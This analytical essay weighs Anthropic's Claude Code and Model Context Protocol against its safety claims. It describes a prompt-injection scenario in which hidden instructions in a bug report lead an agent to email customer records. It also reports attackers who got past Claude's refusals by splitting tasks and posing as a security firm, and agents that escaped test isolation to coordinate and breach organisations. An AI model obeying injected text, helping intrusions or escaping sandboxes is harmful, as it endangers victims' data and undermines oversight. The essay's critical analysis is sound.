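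Anthropic has not tried to keep its models out of rival harnesses, but it has mostly reserved the discount for its own software. The discount probably matters more to a programmer choosing a tool than whether the source code is public. The policy also has a drawback. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) described the May limits as an opening for OpenAI to attract heavy users to Codex.

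### The source code leak

On 31 March 2026 the security researcher Chaofan Shou found that version 2.1.88 of Claude Code included a source map, a file that translates the compressed program back into readable code. The map covered nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to The Hacker News (2026). Anthropic withdrew the version, but by then people had copied the code on GitHub more than 40,000 times (*Inside Claude Code*). Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it exposed no customer data or credentials. The company had made much the same mistake in February 2025, the month Claude Code first appeared, according to BeyondMachines' *Anthropic's Claude Code source code leaked through npm registry misconfiguration*.

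Readers of the code learned how the loop, the tools and the permission checks fit together, and found traces of unreleased features called Kairos and autoDream. They also found an "Undercover Mode", which stops the model from mentioning internal codenames when Anthropic's employees work on public projects. The code did not include the model or show how Anthropic trained it.

Claude Code's revenue kept growing quickly into June after the leak let competitors read the harness, which suggests the harness was not a large part of Anthropic's advantage. Growth slowed in August, but by then OpenAI had also put Codex in front of ChatGPT's users. The leak is an imperfect test because, unlike an open release, it gave rivals no licence to use the code. A large company's lawyers would probably keep its engineers away from the files.

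### Which choice spread capability more

Making Claude Code open source would probably have done little to improve what agents can do. Programmers who wanted a harness to adapt already had Codex CLI, OpenCode and others, and a far simpler harness did about as well in Liu and Han's tests. Rivals could already copy the features Anthropic documents.

The protocol spread further among companies. A developer can use it with any model, and Anthropic can't withdraw it, whereas OpenClaw's users lost their subscription access in a day. If a common standard would otherwise have come five to eighteen months later, opening MCP also gave Anthropic's competitors one that much sooner.

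Claude Code probably mattered more to individual programmers than MCP did, at least in the first year, because it put a working agent on their computers at a flat price. It also helped the open standard grow, since programmers used it to write many of the new MCP servers.

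## The argument that building agent infrastructure early improves safety

Anthropic also defends its work on agents on safety grounds. The argument is that capable agents were coming whoever built them, so a company worried about the risks should build them early and set an example for the rest. Anthropic has not made this case in full in any single document. Parts of it appear in texts and interviews spread over three years, some from well after the release of the products they justify.

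### What Anthropic said, and when

Anthropic's 2023 essay on AI safety is about research on models. Anthropic argued that the most serious problems might appear only in systems close to human ability, so safety researchers need access to such systems. It added that a company should also learn to put safety research into real products quickly. The essay left open whether future AI would act independently or only produce information for people, so it can't have been a plan for agents. Anthropic also wrote that it had held back the first Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research, until the gap with publicly available models had narrowed.

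The link to products comes from "race to the top," a phrase Dario Amodei often uses. Fortune (2025) explains it as companies competing to build safer systems instead of to release products fastest. His usual example is the responsible scaling policy, a set of rules that ties the development of stronger models to safety measures, which Anthropic was the first to publish. In The Singju Post's transcript *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, he says that Anthropic has often, but "not always," led and caused others to follow.

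When Anthropic launched the Model Context Protocol, it said the aim was better and more relevant responses. It did not give safety as a reason, and it used the word "secure" once, to describe the connections developers could build. Anthropic offered a security rationale in December 2025, when it called open-source software essential to a "secure and innovative ecosystem" for agents. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* (2026) explains the rationale most fully, saying the company made the protocol open so that developers could design security into the infrastructure once instead of patching each deployment.

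The first version of the Model Context Protocol had no standard login, which fits badly with the claim that it was released to make agents safer. The original specification did warn about the danger of running other people's code, so its designers had thought about security, but the idea that releasing the protocol would make agents safer seems to have come later.

Safety's role in the release of Claude Code is less clear. In *Head of Claude Code*, a February 2026 episode of the Lenny's Newsletter podcast, its creator Boris Cherny said Anthropic had released it early to study safety "in the wild", according to Versolexis' edited transcript. He said Anthropic had first used it internally for four or five months because it wasn't sure the tool was safe. He also said that it was "a little hack" at first, and that speed had been the team's only advantage in a crowded market. At launch, Anthropic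 said it wanted to learn how developers use Claude for coding. Studying use also teaches a company about safety, so Cherny's reason may be sincere, but Anthropic didn't give it at the time.

The argument works only if agents were coming anyway, early builders could set the defaults, rivals copy those defaults, and the defaults are safer than what people would otherwise have used. The gain in safety must also outweigh any harm from agents spreading faster.

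### Were agents coming anyway?

Others would almost certainly have built coding agents even if Anthropic had not. Four besides Claude Code were available in 2024, and OpenAI and Google would probably have released terminal agents within about six months of when they did. In The Pragmatic Engineer's *How Claude Code is built*, Cherny describes a "product overhang", meaning that a model can already do something but no product lets it. When his prototype gave Claude access to a set of files, Claude read one, followed the references to others, and kept going until it had an answer. Other developers could buy access to Claude too, so someone else would eventually have noticed that it could do this.

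Cherny's colleagues were slower to see the tool's value. His first internal post about it got two likes, and he says nobody expected a coding tool to run in a terminal. The argument that it would have happened anyway is even weaker for a common tool standard, which might have taken another five to eighteen months without Anthropic.

In *Anthropic*, his notes on the 2023 essay, Matuschak objects that the essay never discusses incentives. He argues that founders, funders and employees all stand to gain from going faster, so a company that says it will resist that pressure needs to explain why it would. The belief that agents are coming anyway is convenient for a company that sells them. It may still be true, but its convenience is a reason to ask for evidence from dates and rival products. That evidence exists for coding agents but is thin for the protocol.

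Inevitability also weakens the next step of the argument, because if a rival would have released much the same thing two months later, Anthropic had only two months to shape it. The argument is strongest if agents were certain to come but their details were still undecided, and if early choices are hard to reverse.

### Does the early builder set the defaults?

Anthropic set the format of tool messages, the names of hooks and the layout of skills. It had much less influence on the defaults that matter most for safety. The Model Context Protocol leaves those defaults to developers, and many applications never ask users for approval, while many servers require no login.

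In Sequoia Capital's *Anthropic's Katelyn Lesse & Angela Jiang*, the two managers from Anthropic's platform team emphasize the protocol's reach. They compare agents with electricity, which changed the world because everyone could plug in. A standard that succeeds through wide adoption can impose few requirements, because each one gives some developers a reason not to adopt it.

Anthropic can set the defaults in Claude Code. In August 2025 it published *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, which it hoped would "help establish emerging standards". The framework's main example of keeping people in control was that Claude Code could read files freely but had to ask before changing anything. A year later Anthropic replaced that default with auto mode. It had good evidence for the change, having found that people approved nearly everything. But a rival that followed the 2025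 example would have adopted a safeguard that Anthropic soon judged ineffective for most users.

### Do rivals copy the safe parts?

Rivals have copied many features from Claude Code, but few of them are safety features. The main exception is hooks, which let a user's script block a dangerous action. Cline asked users for approval in 2024, before Claude Code did, and OpenAI had a sandbox on by default in Codex while Claude Code's was still optional. Cherny cites Anthropic's open-source sandbox as an example of the race to the top because it works with any agent. It is a real contribution, but he doesn't say who has adopted it, and OpenAI and Google built their own.

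The best evidence for the race to the top is that OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks similar to Anthropic's 2023 scaling policy after it appeared. This partly answers Matuschak's question of why other laboratories would pay any attention to Anthropic's safety work. But competition can also weaken the leader's own commitments. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

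### Are the defaults safer than the alternative?

Whether MCP improved safety depends on what would have taken its place. One possibility was a closed system like OpenAI's plugins, where a single company screened developers and ran the store. That would have been less open than MCP but probably safer for inexperienced users trying to find connectors. The other was thousands of private connectors, each with its own flaws and fewer people checking for them.

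Simon Willison raised an objection specific to MCP in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025). He argued that an agent is dangerous when it has access to private data, reads text that an attacker could have written, and can send information out. MCP encourages people to combine tools from different sources, so they can easily give an agent all three abilities without noticing. Someone might connect a database of customer records, a tool that reads public bug reports, and one that sends email. Each is harmless enough alone, but with all three connected, an attacker could file a bug report containing hidden instructions for the agent to email the records to a stranger.

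Anthropic concedes much of this in its 2026 post. It says that an attacker can do more when an agent has more tools, and that its layers of defence together "are not a guarantee". It asks customers to think carefully about which tools and permissions they give an agent. This is sensible, but it leaves the decision with the same users who, according to the post, sometimes tune out repeated prompts. Anthropic's answer to OX Security also left safety to each product's developers.

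Without Claude Code, people would probably have used another agent such as Codex, and no independent test shows which company's defaults cause less harm in ordinary use. Anthropic acknowledges that there is also no rigorous standard test for comparing agents' resistance to prompt injection.

A more persuasive claim is that someone responsible can see how the agents behave. Two cases test this claim, one involving a private company's logs and the other public data.

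### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious activity by some Claude Code users. In November it described the case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) and attributed it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

The attackers chose about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. They built a system around Claude Code and used MCP servers to connect it to hacking tools, most of them ordinary open-source programs. Claude's training should have made it refuse, but the attackers got around this by splitting the attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own and by telling Claude that it worked for a security firm carrying out legitimate tests.

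Claude then examined the targets' systems, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by value. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The attackers got into a few of the targets. Over ten days Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned the accounts, and notified the victims and the authorities.

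If people did only 10% to 20% of the work, the same team could have run five to ten campaigns in the time one would otherwise take. That assumes using Claude didn't add to their work, but it probably did, because someone had to check its results. Claude sometimes claimed to have passwords that didn't work, or presented public information as a secret discovery.

Outside experts questioned the estimate. Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025) quoted a security specialist, Dan Tentler, who refused to believe that attackers could get so much more out of these models than everyone else. Others complained that Anthropic hadn't published the technical traces that would let defenders look for the same group. Only Anthropic has the full logs, so the 80% to 90% figure is the company's judgement of its own product.

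Supporters of the safety argument can say that Anthropic saw the attack and stopped it. If the group had run a freely downloadable model on its own machines, no AI company would have seen the attack. But Anthropic could see the requests because they went through its servers, and it would have seen much the same if the attackers had used Claude in OpenCode or a harness they had written themselves. The case therefore supports having a careful company run the model, but gives little reason for that company to build the harness too.

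MCP gave Anthropic no extra information, because the owners of MCP servers don't report to it. Claude Code and MCP also saved the attackers some work, though probably not much, since skilled state hackers could have found substitutes. Some of the break-ins had succeeded by the time Anthropic finished its investigation.

Anthropic justified releasing such tools by saying that defenders need the same abilities and that its own investigators had used Claude to analyse the data from this attack. This is a reasonable argument for releasing a capable model, but it doesn't address how much freedom the agent around the model should have by default.

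### Public tools as an early warning for regulators

Stein proposes that governments monitor the tools instead of the agents. A regulator would collect the public MCP servers, sort their tools by what they can change and how serious a mistake would be, and track downloads. If a risky category grew quickly, officials would know which companies to ask for interviews or usage data. The UK's AI Security Institute has tried this with the country's financial authorities, and Stein names the Bank of England as its partner.

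Proponents of building early worry about payments, among other risks. A person who sends cryptocurrency to the wrong address usually can't get it back, and an agent can make the same mistake faster and more often. Many agents also run on the same few models, so one faulty update could cause the same error in many places at once. Stein cites the possibility, so far theoretical, of an "agent bank run", in which agents managing many people's money all withdraw it at the same time.

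The number of public servers that can make payments rose about 34-fold between January 2025 and February 2026, roughly in line with the number of public tools of every kind, which rose about 36-fold, from 4,888 to 177,000. The comparison is imprecise because one figure counts servers and the other counts tools, but a regulator would learn more from payments' share of the total than from the raw count. The payment labels are also uncertain, since human checkers agreed with the model's classification 83% of the time, with a kappa of only 0.42.

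Public tools can give some warning of capabilities that are later built into AI products. A regulator watching GitHub would have seen the unofficial calendar server in December 2024, several months before the built-in calendar tools appeared, though this is one favourable example.

The method has the same gaps as Stein's download figures, and it has other limits that will get worse. An agent with a web browser can pay on an ordinary website without a payment tool, so the method would miss it. Stein also warns that the method will stop being useful if agents start writing their own tools as they need them. Most new servers already show signs of help from coding agents. Stein suggests tracking skills next, because even an agent with a browser needs instructions for a particular job, and people publish those too.

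The protocol makes servers easier to monitor, which is the nearest thing it has produced to a safety benefit that would have been harder to get without it. Regulators can search for thousands of servers because the servers share a format and a name. Without a common standard, regulators would have had to find each connector separately. A central plugin store would have held better data, including how often people used each plugin, but only its owner could have seen that data without a legal order. Anthropic didn't mention monitoring when it launched the protocol, so the benefit looks unplanned.

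### Is the gain worth the speed?

Suppose that releasing a product early raises the total number of actions agents take by a fraction g, and that its better defaults cut the harm per action by a fraction c. Total harm falls only if (1 + g) × (1 − c) is less than 1, which means c must be greater than g / (1 + g). If use rises by a quarter, the defaults must cut the harm per action by more than 20%. If use doubles, they must cut it by more than 50%, and if use quadruples, by more than 75%.

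Nobody has measured either number for Anthropic's products against the likely alternatives. The best available figure for c comes from the flagged sessions described earlier, in which serious harm was about 62% less common in auto mode than with manual approval. At that rate, use could grow to about 2.6 times its former level before total harm rose. But the figure compares two settings of Claude Code, while the argument depends on how Claude Code compares with whatever its users would have run instead.

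The formula also counts every harmful action equally, so a deleted file weighs as much as a stolen customer database. It leaves out the benefits of the extra work agents do, which supporters would count, and the value of time, which was at issue in the debate over RLHF.

In a 2023 essay, Anthropic warned against speeding up AI deployment, which sets a demanding standard for its agent infrastructure. MCP seems to add little to what a given model can do, so publishing it arguably didn't break the company's rule against publishing capabilities research, but it probably did speed up deployment. Critics have mostly focused on the models. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes the charge that Anthropic's leaders let investors and staff believe the company would not push the frontier, and then released models such as Claude 3 Opus that it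 described as doing so. The charge doesn't concern Claude Code or MCP, about which the company made no comparable promise.

The clearest safety benefit of building early is what developers learn. Because many people use Claude Code, Anthropic could measure how long agents work alone, how often users approve everything, and what its classifier misses. It has published much of this, and in its 2026 post it asks other developers to do the same. Anthropic would have learned less from a private tool, since its engineers are not typical users. Rivals and regulators can also use these findings, which improve safety only if someone acts on them. The main change so far has been auto mode, which also lets agents do more without asking.

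### The incidents of 2026 and the call to slow down

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which runs a site for sharing AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. METR reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to understand how the test would score them.

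Anthropic had failures of its own. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that Claude models breached the three organisations during misconfigured evaluations going back to April, and that a malicious software package from one model ran on 15 systems. Anthropic now counts four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems.

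These incidents give some reason to doubt the assumption that a safety-minded company will build more carefully, since Anthropic's test environments failed as OpenAI's did. Anthropic's April post had already warned that even a well-trained model is at risk in an exposed environment. None of these sources links the incidents to Claude Code or the Model Context Protocol, so they are not evidence that either product caused harm.

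Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, called for AI development to slow down. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026) describes three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, while Mark Zuckerberg suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary.

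The reports on the essay don't link it to either product, but there is an indirect connection. Amodei wrote that AI systems were starting to improve AI across the industry, and Anthropic's staff use Claude Code for some of that work. But the three steps are about how fast companies develop stronger models. They wouldn't stop anyone from connecting an agent to a bank account or turning off its prompts. Anthropic had made auto mode the default only a month earlier.

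Amodei doesn't contradict himself by wanting every company to slow down while refusing to slow down alone. But his proposal is in tension with the claim that agents were coming anyway. If companies can agree on a pace, the arrival of powerful AI depends partly on their decisions, including Anthropic's. Altman's promise, which came within days, is also the quickest example of a rival following Anthropic on safety, and Anthropic didn't need to ship a product to get it.
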